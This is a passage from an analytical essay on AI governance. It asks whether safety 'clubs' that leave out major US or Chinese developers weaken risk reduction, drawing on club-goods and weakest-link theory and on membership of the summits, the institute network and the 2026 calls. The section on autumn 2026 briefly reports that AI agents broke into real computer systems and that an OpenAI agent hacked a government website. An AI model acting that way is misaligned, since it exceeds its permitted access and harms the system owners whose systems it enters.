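# Do AI safety clubs that leave out major developers weaken risk reduction?

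## What a safety club is and how leaving a developer out could matter

Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI systems through agreements and bodies with limited membership. The dangers range from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to people losing control of a system. The agreements and bodies include a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a network of state institutes that test AI models, and the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers that the G7 group of rich democracies adopted in October 2023. China, the United States or individual companies have been missing from some of them. Only a few organisations, most of them in the United States and China, are frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest level of capability.

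People disagree about how much leaving out a major developer weakens risk reduction. A club without rival developers can often agree sooner and require more of its members, but it has no control over the rivals' models and may know little about them.

### Clubs, universal bodies, deals and alliances

A club arrangement is an agreement or body that admits only some of the states or companies whose conduct matters to its aim. Writers on climate policy tend to define clubs by their number of members instead. For example, *Climate change mitigation* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on climate clubs, counts as a club any international group that starts with fewer members than the UN climate convention.

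The number of countries that join an AI agreement is a poor guide to how much of the relevant conduct it covers. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Any country could sign, but an AI agreement without the United States misses a large part of that conduct, however many small states accept it. Most states host no frontier developer, so a rule about training frontier models loses almost none of its reach when they stay out, though it may lose legitimacy.

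A universal body is open to every state. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, placed fifteen AI instruments on a scale from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. The network of testing institutes scored 0.25, the G7 process 0.30, the Bletchley summit 0.60 and UNESCO's recommendation 1. The scale measures how widely membership extends among states, not how much frontier development an instrument covers. Guey and colleagues also see a trade-off, with Western-led clubs accepting a small membership for cohesion and the most open designs accepting thin norms for breadth.

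A bilateral deal has no way for a third party to join, but one between Washington and Beijing might still cover more frontier AI development than a club of thirty states. An alliance such as NATO exists to protect its members against an outsider, so excluding that outsider is not a defect. A safety club is in a harder position because the conduct of outsiders is part of the danger its members want to reduce.

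### Three kinds of absence

An outsider is a frontier developer, or its host state, that does not take part in a given arrangement. Either can become an outsider in different ways.

Sometimes a club leaves a developer out by not inviting it. China is not a member of the G7 and had no part in writing the G7's Hiroshima code. Guey and colleagues class entry to the G7 process as "values-gated", meaning that a state belongs because it already shares commitments to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Natorski classes the same process as open, since a Friends Group of 54 states and the European Union has formed around it. The two labels describe different stages, since most states had no part in drafting the code but can associate themselves with it now.

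A state can also decline to endorse a text, as the United States did in Paris. It reportedly objected to the words "inclusive and sustainable". China and India both endorsed the text.

Finally, a company can stay out of a club that its government has joined. The United States adopted the Hiroshima code as a G7 member, but the code is voluntary and addressed to developers, so an American developer that ignores it is still an outsider. According to Natorski, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the group of partners around the code. The 2024 Seoul summit also treated companies and governments separately, with a pledge for companies and separate declarations for leaders and ministers.

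The remedy depends on how a developer came to be outside the club. If members left out a state, they can invite it. A state that declined to join will want different terms or some inducement. If a company is outside but its government has joined, that government can legislate to bind the company, which foreign members cannot do.

### Club goods and free-riding

The economist James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why people join clubs. One of its examples is swimming pools, which rich families own privately and families with less money share. Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable, meaning that their owners can keep others from using them, and rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for the next. Bread is a private good because it is both, while clean air is a public good because it is neither. A shared pool is in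 between, because members can lock the gate but, up to a point, one more swimmer takes nothing from the rest.

Past that point the pool gets crowded, so the club has a best size. As a simplification, suppose the pool costs *F* and *n* families split the cost equally. Each pays *F*/*n*, so one more family lowers everyone's fee by roughly *F*/*n*² but leaves everyone a little less room. The club should stop growing when the loss of room outweighs the saving. For a purely private good, the best number of sharers is one person or one family, and for a pure public good there is no upper limit.

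Climate researchers use the term "club good" more loosely, for any benefit that members share and can deny to non-members, whether or not it gets crowded as more members join. This sense fits AI better. Examples include market access and the results of model tests.

The looser sense covers two kinds of club, a distinction Hovi and colleagues take from the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski. A tennis club provides tennis only to those who pay. Other clubs produce something that benefits everybody, such as lower emissions, so outsiders can free-ride, which means benefiting without contributing. AI safety clubs resemble the emissions club far more than the tennis club. If tests in London stop a model from helping somebody to make a pathogen, people in Shanghai are safer too, though no developer there has contributed. A club of this sort therefore needs to add some private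 reward for joining.

Few benefits are both valuable to non-members and easy for a club to withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes advanced chips, which a state could import only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Chips are valuable, and the states that control their supply can withhold them. Safety knowledge is a worse candidate. Hovi and colleagues report an objection by the economist Scott Barrett, who observed that environmental treaties with joint research do not encourage members to hide the results from non-members, probably because doing so would hurt the members themselves. The same seems true of a method for detecting dangerous capabilities, since a club that kept it from an outsider would bear part of the resulting risk.

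A club may still withhold safety knowledge for reasons unrelated to attracting new members. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety research also makes systems more capable, and states do not like to help competitors advance.

### What a club can change

"Risk reduction" covers three things, and a club can improve one while neglecting the others. The first is depth, which is how much an agreement requires of its members and whether they comply. The second is breadth, the number of relevant actors it covers. The third is how much anyone knows about dangerous capabilities.

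An agreement's effect depends on its breadth multiplied by its depth. Hovi and colleagues argue that a climate agreement works only if it combines wide participation, large cuts and high compliance, and they cite the first period of the Kyoto Protocol as a failure. The 37 countries with binding targets produced about 20 per cent of global emissions and promised to cut them by about 5 per cent, so even perfect compliance would have cut the world total by only around 1 per cent. AI risk has no unit like the tonne of carbon, so nobody can do this calculation for a safety code, but the same reasoning applies. A code would leave most of the risk in place if it bound only one developer, however strictly, or if it bound all of them but required almost nothing.

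Knowledge is different because, for a closed model, it depends on the developer's consent. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, and the tester needs the developer to provide access. Even the US government relies on consent from American developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which they would give the government up to 30 days of access before release, as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. A foreign developer outside the club would not be covered by even a voluntary arrangement like this.

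Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and test them. A club can therefore examine an outsider's open-weight model without asking the developer. But it can do so only after the model is released, and by then the model can't be recalled even if the club finds a problem.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the value of shared evaluations and incident reports depends on whether they cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. The relevant actors vary considerably between hazards.

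### Total effort, best effort, weakest link

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is simply the sum of what everyone puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If *x*ᵢ is the effort of actor *i* and *X* is the amount of safety that everybody ends up with, the possibilities are:

- **Total effort:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- **Best effort** (Hirshleifer's "best shot"): *X* = the largest *x*ᵢ
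- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest *x*ᵢ

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian imagines a city defended by walls. If the defence depends on the strength of one wall that everybody helps build, total effort counts. If the attackers will come over at the lowest point, the outcome depends on whoever builds least. If there are several walls, one behind the other, only the highest matters. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is organised around the same rules, and Anomaly (2009) relays some of its real cases in a review. One capable country could divert an asteroid for everyone, while repairing the ozone layer took the efforts of most countries and eradicating polio takes the efforts of all of them.

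Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall from free-riding is smallest when protection depends on the weakest link and largest under the best-effort rule. An actor that neglects its part of a weakest-link defence lowers its own protection too, whereas under the best-effort rule it can safely do nothing if it expects someone else to do more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the predicted pattern in laboratory experiments.

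In Varian's model, each actor places a value *v* on the system holding and pays a cost *c* for each unit of effort. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the system holds at effort *x*, an actor on its own would stop where *vP*′(*x*) = *c*, the point at which the benefit of slightly more effort equals its cost. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody goes beyond the level that suits the actor with the lowest ratio of *v* to *c*, because any extra effort is wasted. The others do not exploit this actor, but they reduce their own effort to its level. Adding actors raises the chance that one of them cares very little or has a very high cost of effort, so Varian concludes that such systems become less reliable as they grow.

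If a danger follows the weakest-link rule strictly and the outsider is the least concerned developer, the club members' stricter rules add no safety, and the members have a reason to drop them. The model also understates the gain from low effort, because it includes only the cost saved. A developer that skips a month of testing may also reach the market first.

### Sorting the AI dangers

A shared testing method comes close to a pure best-effort good, because one good team can invent it and everyone can use it once it is published. Joint membership of a club is not even necessary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a research exchange that May, had contributors from Huawei, Fudan University in Shanghai and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Leaving a developer out of inventing the method does little harm unless that developer employs the best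 researchers. However, the outsider may not use the method, and its use is not a best-effort good.

A patch for a software flaw starts out the same way, since one competent team can write it for everybody. But each operator still has to install it, and somebody may attack in the meantime. Varian accounts for attacks with a variant in which the outcome depends on *x* − *y*, the defender's effort minus the attacker's. An outside developer's model that finds flaws quickly and refuses nobody raises *y*, whatever the club does about *x*. Leaving that developer out still does almost no harm to the club's ability to write a patch, but it does more harm to the chance of writing one in time.

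Incident reporting approximately follows the total-effort rule. Every developer that files reports adds to a shared stock of experience, so a developer's absence shrinks that stock by roughly the developer's share. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same rule to the joint development of safety standards. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their activities to places with lighter rules. This is a form of displacement, the movement of customers, talent or risky work from restrained members to unrestrained outsiders.

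Misuse of an open-weight model is much closer to a weakest-link problem, because somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that is capable enough and will comply, whatever safeguards the others have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about companies, arguing that one firm's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems. But a model too weak to help with the weapon does no damage of this kind even if it has no safeguards, much as Monaco, by Anomaly's reckoning, emits too little to matter in climate policy. An outsider two years behind the frontier may therefore be harmless for two years, and a club could use that time to prepare.

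Loss of control, where a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it, is usually classed as a weakest-link danger too. Blomquist and colleagues reason that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. That is right, but more careful developers also add to the total risk. Suppose three club members each run a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in a given year and one outsider runs a 5 per cent chance, with all the risks independent. (These figures are invented; nobody knows the real ones.) The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95, or about 7.8 per cent. If the club halves each member's risk, the total falls to about 6.4 per cent. If the members change nothing and the outsider halves its own risk, the total falls to about 5.4 per cent.

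In this example, the outsider's efforts would reduce risk more than the whole club's, though the club still achieves something. If the outsider's figure were the same 1 per cent as everyone else's, the club's efforts would reduce risk about three times as much as the outsider's. For loss of control, then, exclusion is decisive only if the outsider is much more careless than the members, or becomes so because of their restraint. Barrett discusses agreements on mutual restraint in a separate chapter from the three rules. The distinction is useful for AI too, because the rules take the outsider's conduct as given, while a competitor may change its conduct in response to the club.

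### The two theses

The case that clubs without a major developer weaken risk reduction rests on five premises.

1. The gravest AI dangers depend mainly on the least careful of the capable developers.
2. At least one outsider is capable enough to be that developer.
3. Members cannot learn enough about an outsider's models to protect themselves against them.
4. Restraint inside a club moves customers, talent or risky work to outsiders, or pushes members to relax their own rules.
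5. States that find themselves shut out build rival institutions, which makes a common agreement harder to reach later.

The opposing case is that willing states and companies should start without the others. It also has five premises.

1. A small, like-minded group agrees sooner, and on stricter rules, than a group that includes its rivals.
2. The members build enough of the world's frontier AI for their own restraint to lower the total risk.
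3. Much of what a club produces, such as test methods and patches, reaches outsiders anyway.
4. Club goods, market pressure or example will in time bring outsiders in, or at least bring their conduct into line.
5. The realistic alternative is a weaker agreement or none at all, and not the same agreement with everybody in it.

The case against clubs contains a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that a club achieves little, which follows if the premises about careless outsiders and missing knowledge hold. The stronger claim is that a club makes things worse, which also requires showing that it causes displacement or rival institutions and that the resulting harm outweighs whatever the club achieves. The Carnegie Endowment warns that dissatisfied states may shop around among forums or create competing ones, and it calls Britain's decision to include China at Bletchley prudent.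 It also accepts that narrow coalitions can act faster.

The opposing argument depends mostly on the premise that a smaller club can agree faster and on stricter rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* says that groups such as the G7 can often set policy more quickly because their members are already somewhat aligned. Hovi and colleagues note that the consensus rule in the UN climate talks gives the least enthusiastic party a veto. But a small club isn't necessarily a like-minded one. *Climate clubs* (Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, 2021) distinguishes groups of ambitious countries from groups of powerful ones, and reports that the powerful usually settle on the lowest common denominator even when there are few of them. A small club that included both the United States and China might therefore reach agreement quickly but commit its members to very little.

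Critics also tend to compare clubs with an agreement that includes every major developer, while defenders tend to compare them with no agreement. Both comparisons have some basis in recent AI summits. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and India all supported the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Fifteen months later, in Paris, China and India signed the summit statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

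## Who belongs to the summits, the institute network and the G7 code

The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had both sent senior people to the summit. This happens often enough in AI diplomacy that a list of participants is poor evidence of who accepted an agreement. Many of the agreements also have only states or only companies as signatories, so many developers can attend a summit that produces a text none of them has signed.

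This section compares the arrangements using the same nine developers, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. The choice is somewhat arbitrary. It leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, and Mistral in France. A list drawn up in 2023 would have been different.

### China at Bletchley

Britain invited China to the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, despite objections from some politicians in the governing party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak replied in a speech a week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all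 the leading AI powers. Neither really answered the other, because Truss was concerned with trust and Sunak with including every major power.

China accepted and sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Alibaba and another large Chinese company, Tencent, attended, as did all five of the American developers. The 28 countries at the summit and the European Union, but no companies, signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

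The group was smaller on the second day. British ministers had said beforehand that some sessions would be for like-minded countries and might not be suitable for China. Ten countries and the EU met with companies to discuss how governments should test new models before and after release. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and none was Chinese.

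China joined the Bletchley summit's declaration, which set out shared concerns, but it was not included in the session on testing. That session was the part of the summit that might have given outsiders some knowledge of one another's models.

### From the inner group to the Network

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session, where they adopted the Seoul Declaration. China took no part in that session. It sent a representative to the ministers' meeting a day later but did not sign the ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed.

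The leaders also signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which led to the institute network. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the plan for the network in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and looked like potential members, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last open place.

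The ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to work on research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and involving countries "in all regions of the world". They gave no reason for China's absence.

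The Network may have left China out because it inherited the membership of the group that had met without China at Bletchley and Seoul. This explanation is more likely than China's lack of a national AI safety institute at the time, because the founders also admitted other "government mandated offices", and CSIS treated the membership of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that those countries would set up institutes later. Leaving China out was still a choice, since the members were willing to change the inherited membership to admit Kenya.

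CSIS recommended the Network to American readers partly because it would extend US leadership and because the safety practices it shaped would "predominantly affect U.S. companies". No company belongs to the Network, but American developers are connected to it through the US institute, while Chinese developers had no such connection. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on tests.

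The Network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. It kept the same ten members, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The British institute, which announced the change, called it a "re-focus" on methods of testing and evaluation. MLex, a regulatory news service, used the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though the members did not give that as a reason. The United States' continued membership matters more for the Network's coverage than the new name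 does.

### The companies that signed at Seoul and report to the G7

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge for companies. Sixteen companies signed at first, including all five American developers and Zhipu. Four more joined later, including two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the nine developers compared here, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed. DeepSeek and Moonshot were little known outside China in May 2024, so the gap in membership looked smaller then than it does now.

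The signatories of the Seoul pledge promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Whether they did so concerns the agreement's depth. Its membership was broader than that of any other agreement in which companies made their own commitments. It was also the only one of these agreements to include a leading Chinese developer, although China did not attend the summit's leaders' session, which shows that a company can join a club when its government has not.

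The G7 published the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code had no reporting system until February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened one. That April, the OECD published the first reports from about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not report in that round, and neither did any Chinese developer.

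Organisations from countries outside the G7 can also report, so China's absence from the group does not fully explain why no Chinese company did. Meta and xAI had not reported either, although the US government helped to write the code.

Reporting also takes more work than joining a list of supporters. A developer has to describe publicly how it identifies and manages risks, which means making some claims that others could check. This extra work probably explains some of the fall in numbers between the Seoul pledge and the G7 reports.

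### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The US vice-president, JD Vance, and a Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, both attended. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also came, but the main statement was for governments to sign.

The United States and Britain gave different reasons for not signing. Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry, which fits reports that the United States disliked the statement's language on inclusion and sustainability. A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

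If the British explanation is accurate, the United States stayed out because the statement went too far and Britain because it did not go far enough, so no single change to the wording would have satisfied both. The refusals also did less harm to safety than the headlines suggested, because the statement contained little about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity partly for that reason.

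A year later, in February 2026, about 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the widest agreement of the series. But at the same summit the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether. Its endorsement of a voluntary text evidently did not signal a change in that position.

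### Autumn 2026

Three more agreements followed within two months, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems.

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

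The 22 names on the launch list are Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Finland has two because its president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) gave the figure as 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined by then, or Finland may have been counted twice.

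Accounts also differ on whether France signed. It is not on the launch list, and the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique reported its absence two days later in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. India, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and China were missing too. The call remained open to other leaders, so France may have endorsed it later. Le Monde Informatique cautioned that a missing signature does not amount to opposition. France's November declaration supports that reading, because it cites the September call as part of the groundwork.

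The signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of them hosts any of the nine developers. They asked for mandatory tests of models built almost entirely in two countries that had not signed.

At the end of September 2026, executives of American AI and technology firms signed an accord at the White House to "self-police" the development of AI. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) dates from 30 September, a week after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website. Because the accord is only "morally binding", the US government cannot enforce it, and foreign governments have even less power over it.

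Both governments and companies signed the third agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists among the participants the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

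The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and press reports gave the same totals. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which leaves nine companies.

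Most of the difference is probably due to timing. The Canadian government noted that the list "is being updated", and its copy of the declaration seems to be an earlier draft. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian text leaves out verification. The Dutch list is therefore the better guide to the final membership.

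Eight states certainly or almost certainly signed, but Japan's signature is in doubt. On 11 November, after the Dutch list had appeared, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had taken part in the meeting but had not signed its final document. Ziegler may have been describing Japan's position on the day of the meeting, or the Dutch government may have made a mistake. Nobody has explained why Sakana AI disappeared from the list. These uncertainties don't affect the count for the nine developers, of which only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

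Five of the six states on the Paris Call's first list had also signed the September call, and France was the only newcomer. Fifteen of the September signatories, including Germany and Spain, are on neither of the November lists. Twenty countries signed the September call, which made a request of other countries' companies. Fewer than half as many joined the Paris Call, which also set out commitments for governments, such as confidential channels for whistleblowers and the publication of evaluation results.

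The United States was still willing to join some clubs. In mid-November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. China's absence is no surprise, since this purpose makes the group closer to an alliance than to a safety club.

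### The membership compared

In the table, a developer counts as present in an agreement between states if its government signed or joined. For agreements that ask companies to sign or report, a developer counts as present only if it did so itself.

| Arrangement | Date | States | Frontier developers present | Frontier developers absent | Reason for absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | October 2023; first company reports April 2025 | G7 and the EU | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta, xAI, all four Chinese developers | Reporting is voluntary; China is not in the G7 |
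| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 and the EU | All nine | None | Does not apply |
| Bletchley testing session | 2 November 2023 | 10 and the EU | All five American developers | All four Chinese developers | Britain kept some sessions for like-minded countries |
| Seoul leaders' and ministers' texts | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders: 10 and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | All five American developers | All four Chinese developers | China was not in the leaders' session and did not sign the ministers' text |
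| Seoul company commitments | From 21 May 2024 | None; companies only | All five American developers, Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | They did not take up a voluntary pledge |
| The Network | 21 November 2024 | 9 and the EU | All five American developers | All four Chinese developers | China is not a member; the founders gave no reason |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | More than 60 | All four Chinese developers | All five American developers | The US government refused to sign |
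| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | About 90, including international organisations | All nine | None | Does not apply |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission at launch | None | All nine | The US and China were not among the signatories of an open text |
| White House accord | Late September 2026 | None; companies only | American firms | All four Chinese developers | The accord was among American firms |
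| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 6 on the first list, 9 on a later one | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI, all four Chinese developers | They have not signed an open text |

Until the end of 2024, the United States belonged to every arrangement between states in the table, while China had signed only the Bletchley Declaration. The United States is missing from some of the more recent arrangements, but China has not taken its place. The Paris summit statement is the only text that China signed and the United States did not. Both were missing from the September call at its launch, and neither has signed the Paris Call.

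China has founded its own international AI organisation, and Washington and Beijing also talk to each other directly. But neither of the main host states backs the two agreements of autumn 2026 in which governments asked most directly for outside testing of frontier models.

How parties end up outside these arrangements has also changed. Britain chose who attended the second day at Bletchley, and the Network's founders chose its members. The September call and the Paris Call are, at least formally, open to new signatories. An invitation might have brought China into the Network in 2024, but it would do little to bring Washington and Beijing into a text they can already sign and have not.

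Company participation has fallen. Six of the nine developers signed the Seoul commitments, three reported on the Hiroshima code in its first round, and two have signed the Paris Call. These undertakings differ in kind, so the numbers do not show a steady decline in commitment, and Google, Meta and xAI have not withdrawn from the Seoul pledge by staying out of a later one. Still, a government looking for a single list of developers that have promised to manage severe risks would find more of the nine on the 2024 list than on the November 2026 one.

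Anthropic and OpenAI have joined the Paris Call, but the US government has not. Both companies have promised to disclose known risks and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation. If either breaks its promise, France and Canada can complain or restrict its business in their own markets, but the US government, which has the most power over both companies, has made no commitment to the signatories.

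## Whether small groups agree on norms faster

Governments that leave out a major developer usually hope for an earlier and stricter agreement in return. The agreement also has to change what developers do. The evidence on speed is reasonably good, but the evidence is mixed on strictness and thin on developers' conduct.

### Fewer parties at the table

Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, gives several reasons why small groups should agree sooner. Their negotiators have fewer national circumstances to accommodate and fewer side deals to strike, and can more easily trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. If they meet in private, they also have less reason to posture. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. The leaders of the main emitters, including the United States, China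 and India, then met informally and agreed on the Copenhagen Accord. But Falkner points out that they did so by avoiding the hardest questions, especially how to divide the burden of cutting emissions.

The best-known popular argument for small groups also depends on including the most important countries. In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím recommends inviting the smallest number of countries that can have the largest possible impact on a problem. For climate change, he put the number at about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. By the same rule, the number for frontier AI would be close to two, since all nine developers compared above are American or Chinese. The Network has ten members but includes only one of those two countries, and Naím's argument does not support leaving out a major power.

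Negotiations can stay small even when the membership is large. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, describes how the institutions founded after 1945, such as the International Monetary Fund, kept entry requirements low enough for weaker states to join. A few great powers still did much of the bargaining inside them. A summit could work the same way, with a handful of governments drafting a text that many more then sign.

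The best direct evidence on speed comes from trade. Rose and Moser (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They used a Cox model to estimate how each factor changed the chance that ongoing talks would conclude at a given moment. Talks lasted longer when they involved more countries or countries from different regions. Richer and more open economies finished sooner. This supports the claim that small groups agree faster, but it also suggests that, in groups of the same size, similar countries would agree faster than dissimilar ones.

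However, some agreements are quick to negotiate because they require little of their signatories. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of international agreements, those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments presumably bargain harder over terms they expect to be bound by for decades. Most AI agreements are voluntary and signatories can leave at any time, so we should expect them to be quick to negotiate, whoever is involved.

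### How long the AI texts took

The table counts months from when governments announced or mandated a process to its first result. The starting point for the Seoul commitments is somewhat arbitrary because no government formally ordered them. The count begins at the Bletchley summit, where Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul meeting.

| Arrangement | Parties | Start | Result | Months | What it requires |
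|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | G7 and the EU | May 2023 | Text, October 2023 | 5 | Eleven voluntary actions for developers |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | June 2023 | Text, November 2023 | 5 | Nothing specific |
| UN resolution on safe AI | All UN members | Late 2023 | Text, March 2024 | Nearly 4 | Nothing binding |
| Seoul company commitments | 16 companies at first | November 2023 | Text, May 2024 | 6½ | A published framework for severe risks |
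| The Network's joint tests | Ten members | May 2024 | First test, November 2024 | 6 | Nothing from developers |
| UN scientific panel | All UN members | September 2024 | Rules, August 2025; members, February 2026 | 11 and 17 | An annual report from the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | September 2024 | First meeting, scheduled for July 2026 | About 21 | Attendance |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 46 member states, the EU and 11 others | April 2022 | Text, May 2024 | 25 | Legal duties for states that ratify |

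The two AI agreements reached in autumn 2023 give little support to the idea that clubs are faster. The G7 took five months to agree on the Hiroshima code. Britain took about as long to arrange a summit and get 28 countries, including China, to sign a declaration. The UN General Assembly was faster, adopting a resolution sponsored by the United States without a vote after nearly four months of negotiation. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that China later sponsored its own resolution and that each country supported the other's.

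The G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code in five months, and it is more detailed than either of the texts from wider groups. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, publish reports on their capabilities and limits, and invest in security. But the code sets no risk thresholds, deadlines or penalties.

Clubs have a clearer advantage in setting up technical work. The Network's future members announced their plan in May 2024 and had completed a joint test by their first meeting six months later. UN members approved a scientific panel in September 2024, took eleven months to agree on its rules, and did not appoint its 40 members until February 2026. The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) warned that housing the Network in a body such as the UN or the OECD could slow its response to new risks and make it harder to access companies' models.

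Still, the UN had the harder task, because its members had to design a panel with regional balance and conflict-of-interest rules, while the Network inherited most of its members from an earlier summit. The United States voted against the panel's appointments, but they passed because the General Assembly can decide by majority. A large body that needed everyone's consent might not have a panel.

The convention negotiated at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, took far longer than the voluntary texts. Its parties were mostly democracies and did not include China, so disagreement with China can't explain the delay. The treaty would be legally binding, which probably slowed the negotiations more than the number of parties did.

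### Whether a smaller group gets stricter terms

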